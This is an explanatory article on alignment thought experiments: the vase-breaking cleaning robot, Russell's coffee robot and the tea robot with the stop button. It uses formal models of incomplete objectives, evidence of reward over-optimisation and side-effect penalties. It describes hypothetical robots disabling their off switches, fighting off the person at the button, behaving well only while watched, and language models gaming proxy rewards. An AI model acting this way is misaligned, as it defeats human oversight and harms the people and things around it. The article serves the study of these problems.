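# Household robot thought experiments in AI alignment: the tea, the coffee and the vase

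## The three robots and where they come from

Household robot thought experiments are short imagined cases in which a robot does harm while carrying out a simple domestic errand. They belong to the literature on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. The robot works properly and carries out its instruction efficiently, but it breaks or hurts something that nobody thought to mention.

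Three robots recur in these thought experiments. An office-cleaning robot knocks over a vase, a coffee-fetching robot disables its own off switch, and a tea-making robot with a baby in its path fights off the person who reaches for its stop button to save the child. All three appeared between June 2016 and March 2017, and each has an identifiable author. They all rely on the idea of an objective, the quantity a machine is designed to maximize. The vase and tea examples are meant to show that a robot will harm an object or a person that its objective leaves out. The coffee example is meant to show that a robot's off switch becomes an obstacle to its errand.

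### Who told which story, and why

The vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), a research agenda by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It sets out five technical problems that they thought machine learning researchers could start on at once. They were reacting to a public debate about superintelligent machines that they found too speculative and imprecise. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing precision to AI safety* (2016), the stated motive is likewise to ground the worry in real machine learning research. The paper therefore deals with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from a badly chosen objective, a careless training process or some other error of implementation. To keep the discussion concrete, they invented a robot that cleans up messes in an office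 with ordinary tools and used it to illustrate all five problems. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. If it learns by experiment, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the vase twice. In the opening list, a cleaning robot knocks it over because it can clean faster that way. In the fuller discussion, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it "will probably knock over the vase". A designer who foresaw this could subtract something from the reward for a broken vase. But the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and it may not be feasible to list and penalise every possible disruption. The vase represents all the disruptions missing from such a list. The paper attributes the problem to designers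 formalising "perform task X" when what they really want is closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

Russell's coffee robot dates from the same month but illustrates a different problem, self-preservation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, introduced it to general readers in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* in the June 2016 issue of Scientific American. He argues that a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee will have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. The robot needs no built-in survival instinct to have this incentive, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. Russell also dismisses the Hollywood picture of a machine that spontaneously turns evil. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, a publishing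 project of the Spanish bank, he credits the underlying argument to Stephen Omohundro, who observed in 2008 that intelligent entities will tend to preserve themselves whatever their objectives.

The line that made the example famous, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", came a little later and was in workshop slides by Russell (2017) by January of that year. In his TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) called it the one thing to remember and told the audience to repeat it three times a day. He also acted out the robot's reasoning. It considers how it might fail to fetch the coffee, realizes that someone might switch it off, and concludes that it must disable the switch and probably taser the other people in Starbucks. In later lecture slides, Russell compressed this into a syllogism: I must fetch the coffee; I can't fetch it if I'm dead; therefore I must disable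 my off switch.

Russell also made the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an online account of the book's argument, explains the middle step, which is that the task of serving coffee contains an implicit subgoal of avoiding being switched off. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article based on one of the book's chapters, makes the point without the coffee example. In it, Russell answers colleagues who say that people can always switch a dangerous machine off, the claim the coffee example is meant to rebut. In both the 2016 article and the TED talk, Russell also uses the example to introduce his remedy, a robot that serves human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are.

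The tea robot comes from *AI "stop button" problem* (Miles, 2017), a popular video released on 3 March 2017 on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. In it Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience, discusses how to put an on/off switch on a general artificial intelligence, a machine that can act in as wide a range of situations as a person can. TheTVDB's catalogue entry, *AI "Stop Button" Problem* (2020), lists the same date and a running time of 20 minutes.

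Viewers remembered the baby in Miles's video but described its fate differently. Boing Boing's *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem* (2017) linked to the video six days after it appeared, and readers argued in the comments. One wrote that if pressing the button is worth even fractionally less to the robot than making tea, "the robot crushes the baby". Another described a robot about to crush the baby in pursuit of the tea. A second Computerphile video, from about a year after the Amodei paper, refers back to "the robot running over the baby", according to the subtitles on VoiceTube, a language-learning site. A machine-made digest, Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, has the baby in the robot's path and the robot fighting off the person who goes for the button. These paraphrases broadly agree on the plot, but they don't establish whether Miles's robot crushed the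 baby, ran it over or only threatened to, and none of them can be relied on for his wording.

In this story, the danger to the baby is the reason to press the button. The tea robot therefore combines two dangers that the other examples treat separately: harm to something the robot isn't scored on, as with the vase, and resistance to shutdown, as with the coffee. Amodei and colleagues mention shutdown only in passing, as "an interesting problem in its own right". In Russell's 2016 article, the robot has a reason to disable its off switch before it has done anything wrong.

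The stories soon became mixed. The second Computerphile video introduces the office-cleaning robot as much the same set-up as the tea and the baby. When Miles retold his own example four years later, on the podcast episode Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), he replaced the baby with a vase on a narrow plinth in the robot's way. The robot knocks the vase over because nobody specified that it mattered, and when the owner rushes to the button, the robot prevents the press. Miles also added a cleverer robot, which spares the vase for as long as the button is within the owner's reach and breaks it afterwards. Gizmodo Australia, reporting on the Amodei paper, changed the office vase to "grandma's vase". Russell has another household robot, which finds nothing in the fridge and cooks the cat for the family's dinner because it has not learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs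 its nutritional value. By 2023 the coffee errand was in common use. Warner (2023) began a public lecture on AI with "a little story about a coffee robot", set in an office that had no coffee machine.

Blending the three robots does little harm in a talk. It matters more when someone proposes a remedy, because a baby, unlike a vase, can't be replaced, and because a robot that never breaks anything may still block its off switch.

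### The machine that all three stories assume

The tea, coffee and mop thought experiments all model the robot as an optimiser, a machine that picks the available action it expects to score highest on its objective. Researchers call the objective "reward" when the machine collects it step by step, and "utility" when the objective ranks whole outcomes.

A small tea errand is enough to show the parts working. A robot stands in the kitchen with a full cup. The corridor to the desk has a plinth in it, and on the plinth is a vase. Four states cover everything the example needs:

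- the robot is in the kitchen, with the cup;
- the tea is on the desk and the vase is whole;
- the tea is on the desk and the vase is broken;
- the robot is off, the vase is whole and there is no tea.

The robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the cup, whatever happens to the vase, and 0 if it is switched off first. It can take the short route, straight through the plinth, or the long route around it. Somebody may switch it off before it reaches the plinth or the desk. The chance of this is 1 per cent on the short route and 3 per cent on the long one, which takes more time. The robot can also disable its switch before it leaves, without any penalty, which reduces the chance to zero. These figures are illustrative.

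A description of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a mathematical model of a task, made of states, actions, chances of moving between states, and rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those chances depend only on the present state and the chosen action, and never on the earlier history. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Only the kitchen offers a choice here, so there are four policies to compare. The expected reward of each is the sum, over the states it may lead to, of the chance of reaching that state times the reward there:

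expected reward(action) = Σ P(next state | kitchen, action) × R(next state)

For the long route with the switch left alone this gives 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97.

| Policy | Tea, vase whole | Tea, vase broken | Off, no tea | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Short route | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Disable switch, long route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disable switch, short route | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

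If the robot cannot reach its switch, only the first two rows of the table apply. The short route scores 0.02 higher, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not call for and the objective does not score. Every number in the table would be the same if a baby sat in the corridor instead of the vase. The margin is small but enough for an optimiser, and Amodei and colleagues likewise warn of major disruption in return for "even a tiny advantage".

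The last two rows show the coffee argument. Disabling the switch raises the expected reward to 1, although the reward includes nothing for staying on. The robot values staying on only because it cannot get the tea when it is off. This makes staying on an instrumental goal, meaning a goal pursued as a means to another. Once the switch is disabled, both routes score 1, so the robot has no reason either to break the vase or to spare it. In this model, the robot is indifferent to harm and favours the harmful route only when it is slightly better for getting the tea.

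Miles described nearly the same machine on Clearer Thinking in terms of utility. It assigns 1 to every world with a cup of tea on the desk and 0 to every other, predicts the result of each course of action, and takes the best. He then said, "Nothing in the real world actually behaves this way", and called the maximiser a simplification on which much thinking about AI systems relies. Shortly afterwards he switched from the tea to an example about a company's bank balance.

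The simplification leaves out several difficulties. Somebody has to turn "tea on the desk" into a signal that a computer can measure, a step Miles assumes his designer has completed. The robot in the table also knows every probability exactly, and it knows that it has a switch and what the switch does. A robot vacuum cleaner whose software contains no representation of its power button could not choose the third or fourth row. The robot in the table can compare all four policies, but Miles points out that no real system could work out the result of every possible sequence of actions. He still uses the idealised machine because it describes what engineers are trying to approximate, so its faults should become more visible as they succeed. The table provides no test of this prediction about future systems.

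The example also leaves out learning. The robot in the table starts with the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward, whereas a trained system has whatever behaviour its training produced, which may be clumsy, or sensible only in rooms like those it trained in. For the vase, this omission is deliberate. Amodei and colleagues classify side effects as a problem of wrong objectives, which lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", and treat failures of learning as separate problems. Assuming a perfect learner isolates the fault in the objective, but it also means that the example by itself doesn't show how often an imperfect learner would break the vase. The table has only four states, whereas Russell's more general claim concerns objectives that mention only some of a great many variables.

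The model represents the person who wanted the tea only as a 1 or 3 per cent chance of interruption. It leaves out what she knows about the vase and what she would answer if the robot asked her. Russell's remedy begins by including this information. His robot does not know exactly what she wants, and it treats her reaching for the switch as evidence of her preferences.

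## Why an optimiser drives unmentioned variables to extremes

Russell stated the general claim behind the three stories in November 2014, before any of them had appeared. Edge.org had invited scientists to comment on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that fear of machines taking over adds a layer of religious thinking to a technical field. Russell's comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), describes a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. The system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

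Russell writes "often" but doesn't say under what conditions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes his sentence and objects that its truth is "not immediately obvious". The tea robot broke the vase only because the vase stood on the short route. Whether harming an unscored variable helps with a task depends on how that variable is connected to the scored ones.

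### Ten units of effort

A robot has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, x, and care, y. Its owner values both, with diminishing returns. Going from one unit of care to two is worth as much to her as going from four to eight. Her value is log x + log y, using natural logarithms. The best split is (5, 5), where a tiny increase in speed would be worth exactly as much to her as the care given up for it.

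Now give the robot an objective of x alone and let it start from a cautious (2, 8).

| Speed x (the robot's score) | Care y | Owner's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The robot's score rises with each row of the table and reaches its maximum at (10, 0). The owner gains at first, because the robot began with more care than she needed, but at (8, 2) her value is back to its starting level. After that it keeps falling, without limit as care approaches zero. Between the last two rows, the robot's score improves by 1 per cent, while the owner loses more than four times as much as she lost between (5, 5) and (9, 1).

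Now suppose the robot has no shared budget, but up to 10 units for speed and a separate 10 for care, with no way to convert one into the other. It still sets x to 10, but every value of y now gives the same score, so nothing pushes care down. Care may stay at 8, or fall to zero because of how the robot happens to break ties. An unmentioned variable is always unprotected, but the robot has a reason to push it to an extreme only when doing so raises the score.

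Mentioning a variable in the objective doesn't always protect it. Under an objective of x + 0.1y, the robot still gains 0.9 for each unit of effort it moves from care to speed, so it goes to (10, 0) as before. Under log x + 0.1 log y, care has the same small weight, but the robot keeps about 0.9 units of it. This leaves the owner with a value of 2.11, which is less than she'd like but avoids the collapse. The robot keeps some care because the logarithm gives it diminishing returns, which make the last units too valuable to give up.

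### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete objective is sure to do harm. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a constraint function that also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

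The robot receives a proxy, an objective that stands in for what the person wants. The proxy rises with only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can get. In the effort example, L is 2, J is 1 and C is x + y − 10.

In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If care were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase speed. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not yet have settled. They call the result unsurprising and add that the final state need not be bad, since an attribute's minimum may be harmless.

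The main theorem gives the condition under which the outcome must be bad. For any utility level u, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to u or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the possible states worth at least u to her form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable.

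Compactness guarantees that, among the states worth at least u to the person, one has the highest proxy score. From that state the robot can still raise its score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute, if that attribute is above its floor. The robot's best state is therefore worth less than u to the person.

To say which preferences meet this condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility the person gains from it per unit of the constraint it uses up. In the effort example the sensitivities are 1/x for speed and 1/y for care. Three things together are sufficient for compactness:

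- each sensitivity never rises, and tends to zero, as its attribute grows;
- utility and constraint are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute;
- each attribute always uses up at least some fixed minimum of the constraint per unit.

An owner who valued x + y would fail the first condition, because her sensitivities would never change. Every split of the ten units would be worth ten to her, so she would lose nothing if the robot spent everything on speed. The theorem therefore requires both a shared budget and a person who cares more about each thing as it runs out.

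The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same decline follows for every other pair of attributes. The eventual loss depends on how low each attribute can fall. If none can drop below zero, the best total is 20, with five of each, and fully optimising only two attributes still gives about 14.

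NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) and published its reviews. One reviewer welcomed the paper as a formal version of Russell's sentence. Another thought that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader would infer more than the theorems prove. That reviewer's paraphrase makes the main theorem close to a tautology: going arbitrarily far avoids arbitrary loss only where one can go arbitrarily far without such loss. The reviewer still raised the score to 7 after the authors agreed to simplify the model.

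The criticism is fair about the mathematics, but the theorem is still useful as a list of conditions to check. One is that the constraint binds. If the robot can go faster just by taking a more sensible route, it can improve without making anything else worse, and the model's predictions apply only once such gains run out. Another is that the constraint stays fixed. If the robot invents a better tray that lets it be both faster and gentler, the model no longer applies.

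### Freezing the rest of the world, or revising the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does, any increase in the proxy then makes her better off. Impact penalties, which lower a robot's reward when it changes the world, are meant to approximate this rule without a list of what to leave alone.

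The protection can prevent benefit as well as harm. In the effort example, a robot that must hold care at 8 has only two units left for speed, so nothing improves. The rule also suits a world in which only the robot changes anything. One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that if a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting it to hold the height constant.

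The other remedy is to keep a person involved. At regular intervals she checks the state of the world and gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing, because in the worst case the robot gains a tiny amount ε of a scored attribute while destroying 1/ε of an unscored one, so her safest choice is to switch it off at once.

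Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only to gain more of a scored one. They prove that a proxy built from the attributes the robot's owner cares about most in the present state (those with the highest sensitivities) makes her better off for some distance around that state. When her ranking of the attributes changes, she revises the proxy.

For the robot at (2, 8), the sensitivity of speed is 1/2 and that of care is 1/8, so the owner should ask for speed. She should stop the robot at (5, 5), where the two sensitivities are equal. If she checks only after it has moved seven units of effort from care to speed, it will be at (9, 1) and she will be worse off than when it began. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly relative to her reaction time. It also requires that the robot not interfere with her revisions.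 In the model, combining both remedies, so that the robot trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and leaves the others unchanged, leads to the best possible state.

To compute sensitivities, a person needs to know only how she values things near the present state, but she must still rank every attribute, including those, like the vase, that she has never thought about. A reviewer overstated this requirement a little by objecting that the computation needs the person's true utility function, and that anyone who had that function could give it to the robot instead.

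### The twenty-first thing

In his conversation on Clearer Thinking, Miles made the same argument without the mathematics. Money, time, matter and energy are limited, he said, so almost everything trades off against almost everything else, and a cleverer system finds more ways to make those trades. Designers often respond by correcting the reward each time they see the system do something wrong. Miles thinks they will never finish, because a system that protects the 20 things its owner values most will probably still destroy the 21st in pursuit of its objective.

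An optimiser may ruin an unmentioned variable for very little gain, as a larger version of the effort example shows. If a robot divides 21 units of effort equally among 21 things, each gets 1. If the objective omits one of them, a robot that values the other 20 as the owner does will give each of those 1.05 units, an increase of 5 per cent, and give the omitted one nothing. If the owner's value is again a sum of logarithms, no such increase can make up for the loss.

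The 21st item on a list ordered by importance may matter little now but a great deal if it ran out. Someone listing the 20 most important things in a kitchen would leave out the air, because there is plenty of it. Sensitivity, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, rises as an attribute is used up, so an omitted item can become the most important one while the robot works. Miles's conclusion still depends on the trade-off, because a list of 20 is long enough if the 21st thing uses nothing that the robot needs.

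### Asking for less

Capping the objective looks like an easier solution. Spencer Greenberg, the host of the podcast, suggested to Miles that an AI that collects money for its owner could receive credit for each pound or dollar up to a million and none after that. If the trouble comes from an objective that always rewards more, a cap should remove it.

Miles gave two answers. The first is that a great many plans yield at least a million, including theft and an enormous loan, and the cap gives the system no reason to prefer the honest ones. The second is that a system that maximises expected utility values a plan that will very probably produce a million slightly less than a certain million. It can therefore always do better by becoming more certain, because, as Miles put it, "There's no cap on the available certainty". It might aim for somewhere between a billion and a trillion to be safe,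 or build machinery to check the balance repeatedly.

The tea errand already had such a cap, since no outcome was worth more than 1, and disabling the switch still paid.

A target in the middle of the range runs into the same trouble. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should make 15 widgets, where ordinary methods yield 10 and efficient ones 15. Only an AI that wanted vastly more would have a reason to dominate the industry. Let v be the number of widgets produced and −(v − 15)² the score. The expected score then splits into two parts:

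E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The AI can bring the second part to zero through ordinary production. The first part, the variance, measures how much output fluctuates because of accidents and late deliveries. Suppose that ordinary production averages 15 widgets with a variance of 4, and that taking control of the suppliers cuts the variance to 0.01. The expected score then improves from −4 to −0.01. So although the target number of widgets is modest, the AI has a reason to push the variance as close to zero as it can. The post adds that this problem doesn't depend on the square, because any score that peaks at 15 penalises spread around it.

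This argument shows that an incentive exists, but shows less about how large it is. A robot that is 99.9 per cent sure of delivering the tea can gain at most 0.001 from further precautions, so a penalty of 0.01 for each precaution would stop it from taking any. Miles's system keeps checking because checking carries no penalty. But such a penalty works only if it applies to the harmful precautions, and one based on effort might not deter the robot from disabling a switch, which may take very little.

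### Where the pressure is weaker

Russell's claim describes what happens at the optimum, which a weak optimiser may never reach. In the effort example, a robot that starts at (2, 8) and stops anywhere before (8, 2) leaves its owner better off than she was, even though its objective is still incomplete. The same faulty objective can therefore help for a long time and then do harm, only because the robot has become better at its task. This is one reason why good behaviour from a less capable machine is limited evidence about how its successor will behave.

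Limits on the variables can also limit the owner's loss. If the motor cannot use more than 8 units of effort and the rest goes to care by default, she ends with 2.77 however hard the robot optimises. Her loss may also be limited even if the variable falls as low as it can. With a value of √x + √y, she gets 4.47 from the best split and 3.16 from a robot that takes no care at all, a loss of less than a third. A vase resembles this case, since the most a robot can do to it is break it. The logarithm is a better model for things whose loss nothing can make up for.

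An omitted variable is safest when the robot needs it to achieve its objective. Suppose the objective counts cups that arrive unspilled, and that this number is proportional to x times y, because a fast robot without care spills everything. The robot then chooses (5, 5), exactly what the owner wants, although nobody told it to value care. But it has learned to be careful with the cup, which may also protect the vase on ordinary trips but not on the one route that saves the most time.

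Miles gave an example of such a link breaking. Image classifiers work well on photographs like those in their training data, but when researchers search for the picture that a classifier rates as most like a dog, the result looks nothing like a dog. In another well-known case, adding faint noise to an image changed a classifier's label from panda, with 60 per cent probability, to gibbon, with 99 per cent. Miles related both cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

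### Over-optimisation in trained models

Language models can be used to test the pattern, because developers routinely train them against proxies. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) starts from the premise that, with a good proxy, raising the expected proxy reward should also raise the expected true reward. The paper's title also claims that some errors in a proxy can help, so an imperfect reward does not always produce a worse model. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the proxy keeps rising while the true measure falls.

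*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a clear case in which the proxy was a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader uses to mark each answer. The model trained on medical questions, and the researchers tracked a more trustworthy "gold" score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult health benchmark outside the training data. Both scores rose for about 240 steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2 per cent and declined, while the proxy climbed to 72 per cent, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

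As in the effort table, the two measures first improved together and later diverged. The medical decline was small. Over steps 400 to 600, the gold score averaged 28.2 per cent, three points below its peak. In the same period, the reward on the training questions averaged 98 per cent, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen nothing wrong.

A legal-reasoning model fared much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) compares the model's answers to 320 held-out examples before and after 476 steps of training. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon, and a score for looking lawyerly rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

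On a smaller set of 84 examples, accuracy dropped early, from 0.50 at step 15 to 0.33 at step 45, when the model's outputs had barely changed from where they started. The correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero during training and often dipped below it. The logged checkpoints therefore show no early period of improvement like the medical model's, and stopping early would have helped little.

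Neither experiment has a budget as explicit as ten units of effort. They show that training on a proxy can lower what the proxy was supposed to represent, but not that the model was trading one against the other or would have continued to an extreme. The evidence for over-optimisation is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested something like their remedy of regular revision. A proxy reward model learned to imitate an expert model's judgements and was updated as training went on. When the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the language model over-optimised it within 200 steps in every round, even though each update had corrected it. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback held up significantly better. In the theorem's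 terms, the robot was moving too fast for the interval between revisions, and a more informative proxy let it go further before the proxy diverged from the expert's judgements.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar limit when people supply the corrections. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, also degrade when the model moves far enough from its starting point.

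## The cleaning robot and the vase: penalising side effects

A designer who penalises side effects one at a time, starting with the broken vase, will miss some. Amodei and colleagues therefore proposed looking for a single general penalty for side effects, so that nobody has to list them.

They had two reasons for thinking this possible. First, very different tasks have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Second, side effects tend to be bad, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and a random change is more likely to spoil the arrangement than improve it.

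In a footnote they compared the difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the problem of specifying all the ways in which an action does not change its environment. A program that plans to move a box has to work out where the box will be, but also that the walls will keep their colour, the lamp will stay on and the door will stay shut. Nobody can write out every such non-effect, and the vase robot's designer likewise can't list everything the robot should leave alone. However, the frame problem is about prediction, and the vase robot may correctly predict that the vase will break and still drive into it, because its objective gives the breakage no weight.

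In 1994, Weld and Etzioni proposed stating safety constraints explicitly. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) wanted a general heuristic against side effects instead. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, they cite Weld and Etzioni's work as an example of an approach that is laborious, breaks easily and is unlikely to carry over to new settings.

### How large the penalty has to be

In the tea errand, a penalty has to make the long route score higher than the short route through the plinth. If the robot cannot reach its switch, the short route scores 0.99 and the long route 0.97. If the designer then subtracts p whenever the vase breaks, the short route scores 0.99(1 − p), because the vase survives in the 1 per cent of cases where somebody switches the robot off first. The robot changes to the long route once p exceeds 0.02/0.99, or just over 0.02. A much larger penalty does no harm here, because the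 vase never breaks on the long route.

A general penalty is harder to set because it also applies to changes the owner asked for. Suppose delivering the tea and breaking the vase each count as one unit of change, and the robot's penalty is β per unit.

| Action | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 |
| Long route | 0.97(1 − β) |
| Short route | 0.99(1 − 2β) |

The robot spares the vase when β is above about 0.02. When β is above 1, the penalty for delivering the tea is larger than the reward, so the robot stands still. The range of β that works is wide only because the measure of change counts the vase as heavily as the tea. If the vase counted for a hundredth of a unit, β would have to be between 0.67 and 1.

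In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) suggest finding the right range by starting with a penalty so large that the robot does nothing, then lowering it until the robot does something useful. In the tea errand, this works if breaking the vase adds even slightly to the penalty. When β is just below 1, delivering the tea is barely worthwhile, and the extra penalty for breaking the vase would make it not worthwhile.

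The method gives no such protection if every route leads through the plinth. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, call such side effects unavoidable and argue that the right balance depends on how much the user will tolerate. In one approach they describe, the user sets a "slack", the maximum task reward the robot may give up, and the robot causes as little harm as it can within that limit. The tea robot would take the long route with a slack of 0.03 but break the vase with a slack of 0.01. They warn against using this approach where safety is critical, because it puts the task first.

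Some tasks also require damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. A rule against all irreversible changes would forbid the omelette, whatever the reward for it. Krakovna's group, at the AI company DeepMind, therefore preferred a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. At each step the robot receives

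r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, s′ is the baseline, meaning the state against which the penalty measures change, and d is the size of the deviation from it. The designer has to choose both s′ and d, and the early proposals went wrong on each of them.

### Measuring from the starting state

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s′ₜ = s₀. Amodei and colleagues called this very naive, because the robot would resist every change to its surroundings, including changes that people make.

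Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated robot moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The robot is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. They scored behaviour from 0 for the undesired outcome to 1 for the best. A robot without any penalty scored 0.8, since it left the sushi alone most of the time. When they added a penalty measured from the starting state, the score fell to 0 with two of the three deviation measures they tried. An eaten dish can't be restored, so the robot took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it, which the researchers call interference.

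### Measuring from what would have happened anyway

The sushi disappears whether or not the robot is there, so a fairer baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. With this inaction baseline, the robot left the customer's dish alone under all three measures.

A second conveyor belt test exposed a new fault. The belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the robot receives a reward of 50 for taking it off. In the baseline, where the robot does nothing, the vase breaks, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step. With 15 steps to go, the robot loses 15 points if it leaves the vase in safety but almost none if it puts the vase back on the belt, and it has already collected its 50. Krakovna and colleagues found that several versions of the penalty led the robot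 to undo its rescue in this way, which they call offsetting. Without a penalty, the robot scored 0.98.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues avoided offsetting by moving the baseline forward at every step. Their stepwise baseline is the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing instead of its latest action. The robot receives a penalty only once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, and the safe vase then becomes part of the baseline.

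This creates a problem with delayed effects. If a robot places a vase on a moving belt, the vase doesn't break immediately, and by the time it does, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate two futures, one following the action and one following inaction, and penalise the robot for the difference between them. But the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes a case that this fix doesn't cover. A robot has to leave the house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the future breakage as soon as the robot opens the door, which it must do anyway. Because that penalty has already been applied, the robot gains nothing by closing the door behind it. A penalty measured against doing nothing from the start would give it a reason to close it.

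The robot should close the door but should not put the vase back on the belt. Both actions undo something the robot did earlier, and neither baseline distinguishes the good one from the bad one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest leaving that distinction to the task reward. If the robot is rewarded for every moment the vase is whole, and not for lifting it, it has no reason to put the vase back. That is sensible, but it means that someone has to word the reward carefully, which the penalty was meant to make less necessary.

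Doing nothing can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot carrying a heavy box, for which stopping suddenly may be far from passive. The 2018 paper uses the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an automated driver would incur no stepwise penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer needs some knowledge of driving to specify it.

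### Counting the options that remain

A separate problem is that the deviation measure d, the distance between states, depends on how the designer describes those states. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which one description treats as constant and another as always changing.

They also considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings. They might not want a cleaning robot to bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, for instance, even if it has no plan to use the water there. A quantity called empowerment measures how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next, but it is a poor measure of harm. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. A robot that had to keep its empowerment low might even destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking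 it later.

Later proposals penalise the loss of options. The simplest asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the robot needs to get from x to y and γ, a number just below 1, makes slower journeys count for less. The penalty is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase the robot can break a hundred more for free.

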